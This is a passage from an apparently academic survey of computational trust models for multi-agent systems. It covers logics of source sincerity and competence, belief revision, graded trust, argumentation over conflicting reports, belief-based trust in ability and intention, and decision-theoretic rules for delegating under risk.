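Under this analysis, if C told A that p and p turns out to be false, A can conclude that C was either insincere or incompetent about p. The logic does not determine which, so A needs other evidence, such as a record of what C had observed. This conclusion does not follow in BIT without the cautious trust axiom, because BIT alone does not connect trust to what the source believes. *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (Pearce and Uridia, 2015) adds axioms that make the connection, and *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity* (Leturc and Bonnet) presents a separate logic for trust in sincerity.

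The conditional analysis has a weakness because, in ordinary propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources* also assumes that A notices when B has not told it something. If a stranger has never told A that p, A believes that the stranger hasn't, and so also believes that if the stranger tells it p, then p is true. By definition, A then trusts the stranger's validity about every statement the stranger has not made. This trust disappears once the stranger speaks, so it doesn't make A gullible, but A can't use it to decide whom to ask.

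A different conditional can avoid the problem. In *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (2024), one statement supports another if the second is true in the most likely situations where the first is true. Support counts as trust only if the agent also believes the first statement, so silence does not produce trust. This weaker conditional also allows exceptions, which suits sources that are usually right.

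### Believing part of a report

A source can be competent about one part of a message and not another. In an example from *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014), a doctor tells a patient that the patient has a throat infection and that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the diagnosis and ignore the remark about the jewel.

Hunter represents trust by the distinctions a source can draw. A sorts all possible states into groups, and trusts B to tell which group the actual state belongs to but not to distinguish states within a group. Suppose B can tell whether a job is finished but not whether the data are correct. The four possible states then form two groups:

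- finished and correct, finished and incorrect
- unfinished and correct, unfinished and incorrect

If B reports "finished and correct", only one state fits the report. A does not trust B to distinguish that state from "finished and incorrect", so A treats both as possible and learns only "finished". If B reports "finished or correct", the states that fit include both finished and unfinished ones. A then has to treat every state in both groups as possible, so it learns nothing. The model therefore avoids the problem with weakening.

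The agent then uses the weakened report for *belief revision*, the process of changing its beliefs to accommodate new information. In the standard theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, the agent ranks states by plausibility and adopts the most plausible ones that fit the new information. This preserves as much as possible of what it believed before. For example, if A has seen an error in the source file, it may believe that the job is unfinished and the data are incorrect. B then reports "finished and correct", which A weakens to "finished". Of the two finished states, A considers "finished and incorrect" more plausible, so it now believes that the job is finished but still believes that the data are incorrect.

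An agent's beliefs after a report depend on how it ranks the possible states by plausibility. In the necklace example, the patient at first feels healthy and believes that the diamond is real. Hunter concludes that after the doctor's report the patient believes in the infection and still believes that the diamond is real. But Hunter assumes a ranking with only two levels, in which all states other than the one the patient originally believed in are equally plausible. Under that ranking, the patient would stop believing that the diamond is real, even if the doctor had mentioned only the infection. To keep believing it, the patient must rank "infected with a real diamond" as more plausible than "infected with a fake".

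If A trusts two sources on the same point and they disagree, no state fits both reports. Hunter therefore gives each source its own distances between states. The more A trusts a source to tell two states apart, the larger the distance between them. A raises a threshold step by step, ignoring every distinction at or below it, until the reports are compatible. For example, a patient might assign a general practitioner a distance of 1 between having and not having skin cancer, and 2 between having and not having an ear infection, while assigning a specialist 2 for both. If the two doctors disagree about skin cancer, a threshold of 1 removes the practitioner's opinion, and the patient believes the specialist.

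The single threshold can discard too much. If the specialist reports skin cancer and no ear infection, and the practitioner reports an ear infection, their reports become compatible only at a threshold of 2. At that threshold the patient ignores everything either doctor said, including the undisputed diagnosis of skin cancer.

Hunter's states and distances represent competence, not honesty. Hunter remarks that if A suspects B of lying, A has little reason to believe any part of B's message.

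### Full belief and degrees of belief

In all these logics, if A believes two statements, it also believes that both are true. This rule can fail if belief means high probability. Suppose A believes a statement when it gives it a probability above 0.75. A gives a probability of 0.85 to B being sincere about p and 0.85 to B being competent about p, and treats the two as independent. A believes each, so by the rule it also believes that B is both sincere and competent. But the probability of both is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is below A's threshold.

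A higher threshold does not remove the problem. With a threshold of 0.95, A would believe two independent statements at 0.96 each, although their conjunction has a probability of only 0.92. The probability falls further as the number of statements grows. If A has twenty independent reports of finished deliveries, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.36. If A fully believes each report and needs all twenty deliveries for its next job, it will start a job that will probably fail.

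A could believe only statements with a probability of 1, but then it would believe hardly anything it was told. It could instead stop combining its beliefs freely, but then it could no longer derive p by combining its beliefs that B is sincere and that B is competent.

### Demolombe's two grades

*Graded Trust* (Demolombe, 2009) replaces all-or-nothing trust with two grades. Agent A trusts agent B when A believes, with strength g, that a conditional about B holds with regularity h. For B's competence, the conditional is "if B believes something, it is true", so h is how regularly B's beliefs are true, and g is how strongly A believes they are true that regularly. The grades are ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, and need not be numbers.

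Suppose B's beliefs about p were true in four cases out of five. A believes only weakly that B is very competent, because it has seen so few cases. If five more cases confirm the pattern, g rises and h stays the same. If B is wrong in three of those five, h falls. The two grades separate B's competence (h) from the strength of A's belief in it (g), as an expected value and a measure of certainty do for counts. Demolombe suggests that g could be a subjective probability and h an objective frequency. A would then have a probability for each possible frequency, which is what the Beta curve provides.

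Demolombe gives a conjunction the lower of its two grades of belief and a disjunction the higher. If A believes in B's sincerity and competence at 0.85 each, it also believes in their conjunction at 0.85, which removes the conflict with the threshold. Demolombe acknowledges that these rules depart from probability. The lower grade is the highest probability a conjunction could have, and it is correct only if the less likely statement practically guarantees the other. For the twenty independent reports, the rule gives 0.95 instead of 0.36, so A would underestimate the risk that at least one of them is false.

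The rules also conflict with Demolombe's requirement that a statement have only one grade. Suppose agent A grades "B is sincere" at 0.85 and its negation at 0.15, and grades "B is competent" at 0.90 and its negation at 0.10. Then "B is sincere or not sincere" gets 0.85, and "B is competent or not competent" gets 0.90. Both statements are tautologies, so they are equivalent, and equivalent statements must have the same grade in this logic. A can avoid the contradiction only by leaving some negations ungraded, which Demolombe allows.

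Regularities combine differently. If they behave like conditional probabilities, Demolombe's formula for how regularly B's statements are true is

n = (h₁ × k₁) + (h₂ × k₂)

The probability that B's statement is true is n = h₁k₁ + h₂k₂, where h₁ is how often B believes what it says, k₁ is how often its beliefs are true, h₂ is how often B does not believe what it says, and k₂ is how often those insincere statements are true anyway. If h₁ and k₁ are both 0.85, h₂ is 0.15 and n is about 0.72 + 0.15k₂. If half of B's insincere statements are true, n is about 0.80, which is above A's threshold. If one in ten is true, n is about 0.74, which is below it.

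The figure of 0.72 is therefore the probability that B is both sincere and competent. The probability of p can be higher, because an insincere statement may happen to be true. Graded trust does not reconcile full belief with probability. It avoids the conflict for strengths of belief only by making belief in conjunctions too strong, and A must still multiply when it combines regularities. An agent that relies on many reports at once would do better to keep the probabilities and calculate the risk for the task at hand.

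### Sources that contradict one another

If A trusts B about p and C about not-p, and B reports p while C reports not-p, BIT requires A to believe both. Beliefs must be consistent, so A cannot trust both sources, but the logic does not determine which one A should stop trusting. Argumentation-based models let A keep both reports while it works out which to accept.

An *argument* consists of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. One argument can attack another by contradicting its conclusion or a premise. In *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, the premises can include beliefs about a source's sincerity or competence. The agent decides what to accept by looking for a *stable extension*, a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every argument outside the set.

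Suppose B tells A that a job is finished and C tells A that it is unfinished. The two arguments attack each other, so there are two stable extensions, one with each argument, and A has no reason to prefer either. Then D reports that C's monitoring system has been offline all day. D's report attacks C's competence, and nothing attacks D's argument. The only stable extension now contains the arguments from B and D, so A accepts that the job is finished.

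D's report isn't about the job, but it settles the question. According to the survey *Trust and argumentation in multi-agent systems*, Villata and colleagues explicitly represent the trustworthiness of sources to handle such cases. An argument can then fail because its source is unreliable, even if no other source contradicts its content.

Stable extensions do not always exist. If B's only argument is that C is lying, C's is that D is lying, and D's is that B is lying, no set of these arguments is stable, so A gets no answer.

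Other models use degrees of trust to break ties. Tamargo and colleagues judge an argument by its least credible source and decide whether to accept new information before revising any beliefs. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues give an argument the trustworthiness of its most trusted supporter and lower its acceptability if trusted sources attack it. They also keep rejected arguments, so A can accept a report again if it later learns that the source was reliable. Under both rules, ten moderately trusted supporters count for no more than one.

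Judging an argument by its weakest source has the same fault as Demolombe's rule for conjunctions, because an argument that depends on twenty sources is rated as strong as one that depends only on the weakest of them. Tang, Hang and colleagues multiply the beliefs instead in *Towards Argumentation with Symbolic Dempster-Shafer Evidence*. If A has a belief of 0.85 in B's sincerity and 0.85 in its competence, with the remaining 0.15 of each uncertain, an argument that needs both gets a belief of 0.72 and an uncertainty of 0.28. Their method requires independent evidence. In their worked example, they also count evidence that contradicts itself as disbelief in the conclusion, whereas Dempster's rule would discard it.

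Argumentation also takes a lot of computation. Tamargo and colleagues' method must find every possible argument for and against each new statement, and finding even one is an NP-complete problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in all cases. The method also requires A to rank all other agents by credibility, including those it has never met. In related work, Tang and colleagues obtained such a ranking by assuming that trust passes along chains of agents, an assumption that is safe only for referral trust.

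## Trust as a belief about ability and intention

Agent A believes what agent B tells it if A thinks B is sincere and competent on the subject. To rely on B for a job, A needs similar beliefs about what B can and intends to do. Castelfranchi and Falcone build their model of trust from such beliefs. The Beta model computes a probability of success from B's record without considering the reasons for B's successes and failures, whereas in the belief model A derives the probability from those reasons.

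### The seven beliefs

Trust begins with a goal the trustor has, such as getting its data delivered. Castelfranchi and Falcone then list seven beliefs, illustrated here with the delivery example.

| Belief | What A believes |
|---|---|
| Competence | B is able to deliver the data |
| Disposition | B will actually deliver them |
| Dependence | A needs B for the job, or is at least better off using B |
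| Fulfilment | the data will arrive, thanks to B |
| Willingness | B has decided to do the job and intends to do it |
| Persistence | B will not change its mind |
| Self-confidence | B knows that it can do the job |

If B were a script that ran every night, A would need only the first four beliefs. The other three apply when B makes its own decisions, because its disposition then depends on its willingness and persistence. Self-confidence matters because an agent that doubts its own ability may not try.

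Dependence is strong if A has no other way to deliver the data, and weak if A could do it alone but relying on B takes fewer resources. Fulfilment is about the result rather than B. A can expect its data to arrive without knowing what will deliver them, so it can trust that something will happen without trusting any particular agent.

### Trust in the agent and in its circumstances

A's *internal trust* consists of its beliefs about B's competence and disposition, and its *external trust* consists of its beliefs about the network, the receiving server and anything else that might affect the delivery. A can trust B completely but still expect it to fail because the task is impossible, or think the task easy but doubt B.

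Castelfranchi and Falcone give two reasons to separate these beliefs even if A has a single probability of success. First, they call for different remedies. If A doubts the circumstances, it can add a backup connection or set up guarantees against interference. If it doubts B, it has to try to improve B's skills or motivation. Second, an agent might accept a risk that comes from the circumstances but refuse an equal risk that comes from the trustee.

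They present the second reason as a matter of personality and offer no evidence for it. But A has reason to distinguish the two risks even if it cares only about success. If network outages cause B's failures, they will probably affect B's competitors too, so replacing B will achieve little, whereas if B is careless, A should look for another agent.

Strong internal trust can make up for weak external trust, and vice versa. Suppose A wants an overall probability of success of 0.75. A needs an internal trust of about 0.79 if it puts the probability of favorable circumstances at 0.95, and about 0.94 if it puts that probability at only 0.80. Internal and external trust can also influence each other, because a resourceful agent can cope with some external problems and create its own opportunities.

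### Multiplying the beliefs

To calculate a degree of trust between 0 and 1, Castelfranchi and Falcone multiply the credibility of four beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Opportunity represents external trust, and the other three factors represent internal trust. Intention and persistence together give the credibility of the belief that B will do the job. Dependence and self-confidence do not appear in the formula.

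Suppose the degree of trust is the product of ability, intention, opportunity and persistence, and the last two are both 1. If A puts B's ability at 0.75 and its intention at 1, the degree of trust is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if ability is 1 and intention is 0.75. Because the product is the same in both cases, A has to keep the separate factors to know whether to offer B training or a contract that rewards delivery.

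The formula assumes that the factors are independent. Suppose B is able to do 80% of A's jobs and intends to do 80% of them. The formula gives a success rate of 64%. If B intends to do exactly the jobs it is able to do, it succeeds 80% of the time. If the jobs it does not intend to do are all ones it is able to do, it succeeds only 60% of the time. The same two figures are compatible with any success rate from 60% to 80%.

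Independence also conflicts with other parts of the model. An agent that knows its abilities will tend to turn down jobs it cannot do, which links intention to ability. An agent that creates its own opportunities links ability to opportunity.

A can avoid the problem by making each factor conditional on the ones before it. In the example, B is able to do 80% of the jobs and intends to do all of those, so the product is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

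The same method works for the delivery case if A can find out why B failed on two of its ten jobs. Suppose the network went down during one, and B dropped the other for a better-paying customer. The network was then available for nine of the ten jobs. B intended to do all nine, persisted with eight of them, and did those eight well:

9/10 × 9/9 × 8/9 × 8/8 = 8/10

The product equals B's overall success rate. Judging by the factors, a backup connection and a penalty for dropping jobs might help, but training would waste money.

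Small samples cause another difficulty. If A applies the uniform prior of the Beta model to each factor separately, it gets 10/12 × 10/11 × 9/11 × 9/10, or about 0.56, compared with 0.75 when it applies the prior once to the whole record. A stranger gets 0.5 for each of the four factors, so its degree of trust is only 0.06. To give strangers an overall value of 0.5, A would have to start each factor at about 0.84. The more causes of failure A distinguishes, the more its trust in strangers depends on its choice of priors.

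### Where the beliefs come from

A can base these beliefs on its own experience, observation, reasoning, stereotypes, reputation and what other agents tell it. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a belief is well grounded only if its sources are credible. For example, if C tells A that B is able to do the job, A has to judge whether C is sincere and competent on this subject. A can then use the credibility it gives C's statement as the ability factor in its trust in B.

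Beliefs from a single source are not independent. Suppose C reports that B is both able and willing, and A thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the whole report is reliable. The probability that both statements are true is then at least 0.8. If A instead gave each statement a credibility of 0.8 and multiplied the two values, it would get 0.64, which counts its doubt about C twice.

Falcone, Piunti and colleagues present a later version of the model in *From Manifesta to Krypta*. This version combines information from several sources in a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network in which each node stands for a concept and adds up the weighted values of the nodes that feed into it. The trustee's abilities and dispositions and the trustor's experience with the trustee feed into a node for internal factors. That node and one for external conditions feed into a node for trust. A final function keeps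 the result between −1 and 1. If an agent lacks one of the sources, the designer can leave out that branch.

The designer also sets the main weights. Falcone and colleagues give experience and abilities a weight of 1 and dispositions a weight of 0.5. Together, the internal factors count twice as much as the external conditions.

If the values are multiplied, an agent that doesn't intend to do the job gets a degree of trust of 0, however skilled it is. The map adds them, so skill can compensate for unwillingness. If a surgeon's abilities have a value of 1 and dispositions a value of −1, the internal factors come to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without any experience, so A would have positive trust in a highly skilled surgeon who refuses to operate. Zero is also ambiguous in the map, as it is on Marsh's scale.

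### A logical definition of trust in action

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, turn the belief model into a formal definition without numbers. A trusts B to do an action in order to achieve a goal if:

- A has the goal.
- A believes that B is capable of doing the action.
- A believes that B has the power to achieve the goal by doing the action.
- A believes that B intends to do the action.

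B is capable of an action if B can carry it out. B has the power to achieve the goal if the goal is true after every possible way of carrying out the action. The definition needs both conditions. B may be capable of sending a file but lack the power to get it to A because B has the wrong address. The capability condition excludes the case where B cannot send the file at all. In that case B trivially has the power to achieve the goal, because no possible way of sending the file leaves the goal false.

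B intends an action if it prefers to do it now. Herzig and colleagues reason that if an agent is capable of an action and intends to do it, the agent will do it, or at least attempt it. If B carries out the action and has the power to achieve the goal, the goal becomes true. The fulfilment belief therefore follows from the other beliefs. Persistence is unnecessary because the action is about to happen.

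Herzig and colleagues treat capability and power as part of external trust and only intention as part of internal trust, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone treat competence as internal. Agents that exchange separate values for internal and external trust would have to agree on whether competence is internal or external.

The definition covers trust in an action here and now, but A may also trust B before A has a job to give. In this *dispositional trust*, A has a goal that it might adopt one day and believes that B will be capable of acting, have the power to act and intend to act whenever certain conditions hold. For example, B may intend to send a product whenever it believes that A has paid. B may also act because it believes that A wants it to, or that it has an obligation. These conditions matter even if B is generally trustworthy. If A knows that B has misunderstood what A wants, A should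 not trust B with the job.

Since these are full beliefs, the definition has the same conflict with probability as the logics of trust in information.

### Trust as dependence

A definition of trust does not have to mention the trustee's mind. Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, represents trust as a relation between two agents and two conditions:

T(A, B, r, u)

This means A depends on B to bring about u if r holds. For example, A trusts B to deliver the data if A pays. Singh argues that agents in open systems often have no detailed plans or beliefs about one another, especially when they meet through referrals. A designer can still specify what each agent expects of the others, just as a software architect specifies what one component assumes about another.

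Singh proposes rules for how this dependence changes. Suppose A trusts B to deliver if A pays and uploads the data. Once A has paid, its trust depends only on the upload. Once A has done both, B betrays A's trust if it fails to deliver. If B delivers, the trust ends because A has nothing left to expect. In the ordinary sense of the word, A would now trust B more, so Singh's relation is closer to an outstanding claim than to an opinion of B.

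Because of this rule about completed jobs, the rule for splitting trust into parts applies only to parts that B has not yet completed. If A trusts B to send goods and a warranty, A also trusts B to send the goods, unless they have already arrived, in which case A no longer trusts B, in Singh's sense, to send them. Another rule prevents A from trusting B, under the same condition, both to bring about u and to bring about its opposite.

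These rules do not help A decide whom to trust. Singh compares them to the rules of probability, which limit how probabilities relate to each other but do not give their values. A also cannot tell from a betrayal whether B lacked ability or intention, so it does not know whether to offer training or a better contract. Singh allows agents to use beliefs when they apply the relation, and A would need beliefs about B's ability and intention to choose a remedy.

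### Probabilities of intentions

In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) keep beliefs about intentions and give them probabilities. They illustrate their logic with a game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined $15 into $40 and can then share it equally or keep it all. If both care only about money, Bob will keep everything, so Alice should not invest.

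In the model, each agent has goals and an intention that the other cannot observe. Alice is either active and invests with probability 0.9, or passive and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an investor, who looks for long-term profit, or an opportunist. Each agent starts with *preferences*, which in this logic are probabilities for the other's goals and intentions. These probabilities can come from experience or social norms.

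Bob initially gives a probability of 2/3 to Alice being active. He can observe what she does but not her goal. If she invests, he updates the probability by Bayes' rule:

(2/3 × 0.9) ÷ (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7

Huang and colleagues suppose that Bob, if he is an investor, shares the money only when he assigns a probability above 0.7 to Alice being active. His initial probability is 0.67, but Alice's investment raises it to 0.86, so he becomes willing to share.

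Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. After she has invested, the model yields three answers about how far she can rely on him to share.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | chance of sharing under the best intention Bob could adopt | 1 |
| Disposition trust | chance of sharing under the worst intention Bob might actually adopt | 1/2 |
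| Belief that Bob will share | chance of sharing according to Alice's preferences about his intentions | 3/8 |

Competence trust is 1 because Bob is able to share whether he is an investor or an opportunist. Disposition trust is 1/2 because he shares if he is an investor and keeps the money if he is an opportunist. Alice's belief is lower because she thinks even an investor would share only three times in four.

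Disposition trust and belief differ, which is odd because both are meant to reflect Alice's view of what Bob will do. Disposition trust is calculated using Bob's actual rule for forming intentions, which Alice cannot observe. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an alternative based on Alice's preferences, which would give 3/8. They use the simpler definition to avoid dealing with preferences about other agents' preferences. The alternative is better for an agent that has to decide, because it uses only information the agent has.

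Disposition trust is also very sensitive to unlikely intentions. If Bob, as an investor, adopted the intention to share with probability 0.99 and to keep the money with probability 0.01, Alice's disposition trust would fall to 0, because the calculation uses the worst intention with a nonzero probability. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to allow only a few possible intentions in each situation.

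The logic can also express dependence. Alice depends strongly on Bob if his choice of intention determines whether the probability of success reaches the level she requires. She depends weakly on him if she can expect a better result from relying on his intentions than from any change to her own.

Huang and colleagues want a program to check statements such as "Alice will eventually trust Bob to share with probability at least 0.9" against a model of the agents. They prove that no program can do this for every model and every statement in the logic. An agent's beliefs depend on everything it has observed, and this history can grow without limit, so the agent can have infinitely many belief states. A general checker could also determine whether a probabilistic automaton, a simple machine with random transitions, accepts some input with at least a given probability. Earlier work had shown that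 no program can always do this. The problem is undecidable even if the statement concerns only one agent's beliefs.

Huang and colleagues therefore look for restrictions that make checking possible:

- If statements look only a limited number of steps ahead and nest beliefs to a fixed depth, checking takes at most exponential time.
- Statements about the long run are decidable for one agent's beliefs and trust under further restrictions, including that beliefs do not determine intentions and that beliefs about beliefs do not occur. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but probably a lot of time.
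- A program can check in polynomial time how likely an agent is to become certain of a fact that, once true, stays true.

They consider the version with a limited number of steps the most practical basis for a tool. It can handle a single deal or a fixed number of deals, but it can't determine whether trust will last indefinitely.

### Inferring what an agent cannot observe

The main objection to these models is that A cannot observe B's intentions or infer them from outcomes alone. An agent with an ability of 0.75 and an intention of 1 produces the same kind of record as one with an ability of 1 and an intention of 0.75, however many jobs A observes. Bob could learn about Alice's goal from her investment only because he already knew how often active and passive people invest. If he had thought that both invested equally often, he could not have learned anything about her goal from it.

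A can get more information by changing the conditions. If B succeeds more often when A offers a bonus, B's earlier failures were at least partly due to a lack of motivation. But this test takes several jobs, and A may have to choose among agents it has never dealt with.

Falcone and colleagues reply that agents can infer hidden qualities (*krypta*) from observable signs (*manifesta*), using Bacharach and Gambetta's terms. For example, passengers rely on a bus driver they have never met because the signs of the job place the driver in a category, and passengers know roughly what people in that category can do.

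A simulation tested the idea in a medical setting with 100 trustees. Each trustee belonged to a professional category, such as skilled dentist, and a dispositional category, such as careful or impulsive. Each category limited hidden features to a range. On a scale from 0 to 100, a skilled dentist's manual skill was between 80 and 100, and a distracted agent's attention was between 20 and 40. Each task had minimum requirements, and a trustee's result depended on how well its hidden features met them. External conditions could also raise or lower the result.

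The trustors delegated a task in each of 200 rounds, and Falcone and colleagues averaged the results of 30 runs. The table shows average scores for a dental operation. A score of 1 equals the result of the best available trustee.

| How the trustor chose | No external influence | External influence of up to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| past results | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| categories | 0.86 | 0.78 |
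| categories and past results | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| categories and external conditions | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| all three sources | 0.98 | 0.93 |

When external conditions had no influence, the trustor that used only past results needed about 100 rounds to find the best trustee, because it had to try everyone. The trustor that combined past results with categories needed about 25 rounds, because it tried only suitable dentists. Once both had found the best dentist, they did equally well, so categories helped by making learning faster. A trustor that used only categories did well from the start but never learned which dentist was best.

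Using more information did not always improve the score. When the external influence was at most 5%, the trustor that used all three sources scored 0.93, compared with 0.97 for the one that ignored external conditions. Falcone and colleagues suggest that external conditions affected the degree of trust too much. The map gave these conditions a fixed weight, although they mattered much less in this test than when the external influence was 20%.

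Categories also helped less when the task did not call for a particular profession. For an infection that required no specialist, the trustor that combined categories and past results needed about 75 rounds to finish exploring. It scored 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the trustor that used only past results and 0.68 for random choice.

The comparison favours categories in several ways. The trustor that used past results started with no knowledge, while the others knew the ranges that define each category. It also explored inefficiently, because without external influence one trial was enough to reveal how well a trustee performed a task, and it could have stopped searching when it found a very good one. Falcone and colleagues also invented the ranges, basing them on common-sense reasoning rather than medical data.

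Their most important assumption is that signs never mislead and that trustors always identify the right categories. In an open system, an agent that can return under a new identity can also claim a false profession. A third party's certificate would be harder to fake, but A would then have to trust the third party as a source of information.

Even from accurate categories, A learns more about B's general character than about its intention to do a particular job. A careful agent may still drop A's delivery when another customer offers more money, and A could not learn of that offer from the agent's category.

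## Trust and risk: from a degree of trust to a decision

Once agent A has estimated agent B's reliability, it still has to decide whether to give B the job. Marsh's threshold rises with risk, but Marsh says little about how to measure it. A can use decision theory to calculate an exact threshold if it knows what it stands to gain and lose.

### The worn rope

Jøsang uses the example of an old, worn rope to separate the estimate of trust from the decision. In a fire drill, someone asked to climb down the rope from a third-floor window refuses because they think it might break. In a real fire, with no other way out, the same person would probably use it, although neither the rope nor their opinion of it has changed.

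*Reliability trust* is the trustor's estimate of how likely the trustee is to perform, as in Gambetta's definition. *Decision trust* is how willing the trustor is to depend on the trustee in a given situation, "with a feeling of relative security", even though things may go badly. The person has the same reliability trust in the rope during the drill and the fire, but different decision trust. Decision trust also depends on the possible outcomes, on protections such as contracts, and on the trustor's attitude to risk. Most trust models calculate only reliability trust.

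### Trust without an alternative

Jøsang says that the person in the fire trusts the rope. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, would disagree, because they hold that trust requires a reason that concerns the trustee's qualities, not just a lack of alternatives. The case is doubtful even under Jøsang's own definition, since a person who expects the rope to break can feel secure only compared with staying in the fire.

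In *Trust, choice, and self-preservation*, Cofta (2019) describes a patient who urgently needs an operation that only one surgeon can perform. Some researchers hold that trust requires a choice, while others reply that the patient can always refuse. Cofta argued in earlier work that people without a choice may only act as if they trusted. In the 2019 paper, Cofta instead treats self-preservation as the motive for trust, so the patient can trust the surgeon because trusting improves the chance of survival. Choice still seems to matter, since patients in a study Cofta cites expressed more trust when they could choose their doctor than when they could not.

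Much of this dispute is about the word "trust", but it also matters in practice. If A gives B a job because no other agent is available, the decision is not evidence that B is reliable. A reputation system that counted such decisions in B's favour would reward B for having no competitors. A designer can avoid this by storing estimates and decisions separately.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that B succeeds, G what A gains from a success, and L what A loses from a failure. The average result of delegating is

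expected value = p × G − (1 − p) × L

If A gets nothing by refusing, it should delegate when this is above zero, which means when p × (G + L) is greater than L. The rule is therefore to delegate when

p > L ÷ (G + L)

In the delivery case, the threshold is 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75. The more A stands to lose relative to what it can gain, the closer the threshold is to 1.

If refusing has its own value, V, the bar becomes (L + V) ÷ (G + L). If another agent offers A a certain profit of 20, the bar for B rises to 0.80. If A would lose 100 by leaving the data undelivered, the bar falls to 0.50. The same estimate of the rope can therefore lead to opposite decisions in the real fire and the drill. In the fire, staying put is about as bad as falling, so V is close to −L and the bar is close to 0. In the drill, refusing does no harm and the gain from taking part is tiny compared with the possible loss, so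 the bar is close to 1.

A's own record with B gives a probability of exactly 0.75, so A is indifferent between delegating and not. A will prefer to delegate under any discounting rule that gives some weight to C's favourable report. The table shows the expected value under the estimates from the section on reports.

| How A uses C's report | Probability of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
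| ignores it | 0.750 | 0 |
| scales the evidence by C's right reports ÷ 100 | 0.764 | +5 |
| applies the standard discounting rule | 0.775 | +10 |
| applies the standard rule to twenty separate reports | 0.818 | +27 |
| scales the evidence by its belief in C | 0.825 | +30 |
| takes it at face value | 0.844 | +38 |

Scaling the evidence by belief gives the job an estimated value 20 higher than standard discounting does. A delegates to B under both rules, so the choice of rule does not change its earnings, which depend on how B performs.

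The choice of rule affects A's earnings only when it changes the decision. With a loss of 300, the two rules lead to different decisions if the gain is between about 64 and 87. For a gain of 80, A delegates only if its estimate of B's success rate is above 0.79, so it refuses under standard discounting and delegates under scaling. Under scaling, A then earns an average of 13.50 per job if B's true success rate is 0.825, but loses an average of 5.50 if it is 0.775. The better rule is the one with the more accurate estimates, and the expected values in the table are not enough to identify it.

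For a single job, the break-even rule depends only on the probability, not on the amount of evidence behind it, but the amount matters if A has more jobs to give. Suppose A has two identical jobs and only its own record to go on. Delegating the first job is worth 0 on average, but A learns from the result. If B succeeds, A's estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.77, and delegating the second job is worth 7.7 on average. If B fails, A keeps the second job. The chance to learn is therefore worth 0.75 × 7.7, or about 5.8, so A should delegate the first job. If the estimate of 0.75 came from 74 successes in 98 jobs, the chance to learn would be worth only about 0.7. Having little evidence can therefore be a reason to try an agent, provided A can bear the loss.

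### What the rule leaves out

Deutsch's formula for a trusting choice includes a security level K, which raises the required probability to (L + K) ÷ (G + L). With K at 20, A requires a probability of 0.80, so it refuses at 0.775 and delegates at 0.825. A fixed K matters less as the stakes grow. If the gain and loss were both a hundred times larger, a K of 20 would raise the required probability only from 0.75 to 0.7505. An agent that wants to be more careful with large jobs needs a K that grows with them.

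Economists usually represent caution by replacing money with *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the agent. A risk-averse agent gets less extra utility from each additional unit of money. A common utility function is the logarithm of the agent's total funds. With this function, the bar in the delivery case is 0.754 for an agent with funds of 10,000, 0.789 for one with 1,000 and 0.861 for one with 400. An agent with only 300 would refuse at any probability below 1, because a failure would leave it with nothing.

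In *Analysing the Relationship between Risk and Trust*, Jøsang and Lo Presti point out that the shape of a utility function does not fully explain people's attitudes to risk. Many people take a small chance of a large gain but also buy insurance against a large loss. In one of their examples, a lottery sells a million tickets at $1 each for a prize worth $900,000, so a buyer loses 10 cents per ticket on average. If the thrill of taking part is worth 11 cents to the buyer, buying one ticket makes sense, but a second ticket would not double the thrill.

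The break-even rule also treats p as independent of the stakes, which it may not be. Nickel and Vaesen describe an organizer who recruits members for a protest group under a repressive government. The organizer needs better grounds for trust because betrayal could mean prison, but the danger also gives recruits more reason to let the organizer down. Similarly, if B could profit from A's loss, a larger job would give B a stronger motive to cheat, and A would overestimate B's reliability on that job if it judged by B's record on small ones.

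Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage. If the possible loss exceeds the limit, the agent refuses, no matter how unlikely failure is or how large the gain. With a limit of 250, A would refuse the delivery job even at a 0.99 probability of success, when delegating would be worth 96 on average. They think such a limit would be useful for artificial agents as well as for people.

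The limit's main advantage is that it does not depend on the estimate of p. A trustee with a false or carefully built record could raise A's estimate, but it could not make A risk more than the limit. The limit also protects an agent from a loss it could not survive.

Applied literally, however, the limit gives odd results. A would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of losing 300 but could accept an even chance of losing 249. It could also delegate three jobs with a possible loss of 100 each, although one network outage could ruin all three and lose it 300. In the real fire, both using the rope and staying put could be fatal, so the limit would rule out both. The limit is useful only if the agent has a safe alternative, and it should apply to the agent's total exposure rather than to each job.

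Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish several mistakes that people might call too much trust. An agent may overestimate the trustee, or judge it correctly but accept too much risk. It may also demand more evidence than the decision requires, which they regard as excessive caution. More evidence is worth collecting only if the improvement in the decision outweighs the time and resources needed to collect it.

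### A decision surface

Jøsang and Lo Presti observe that people rarely stake everything they own, even on a bet with a positive expected value. They stake a larger share of their capital when success is more likely or the gain is larger. To represent this, Jøsang and Lo Presti express the gain as a multiple of the stake, g. In the delivery case, A stakes 300 to gain 100, so g is 1/3. Their example of a rule for the largest share an agent will stake is

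share of capital = p^(λ ÷ g)

where λ is at least 1 and is higher for a more cautious agent. A graph of this share for every combination of p and g is a *decision surface*. The agent accepts a transaction if the share it has to stake lies below the surface.

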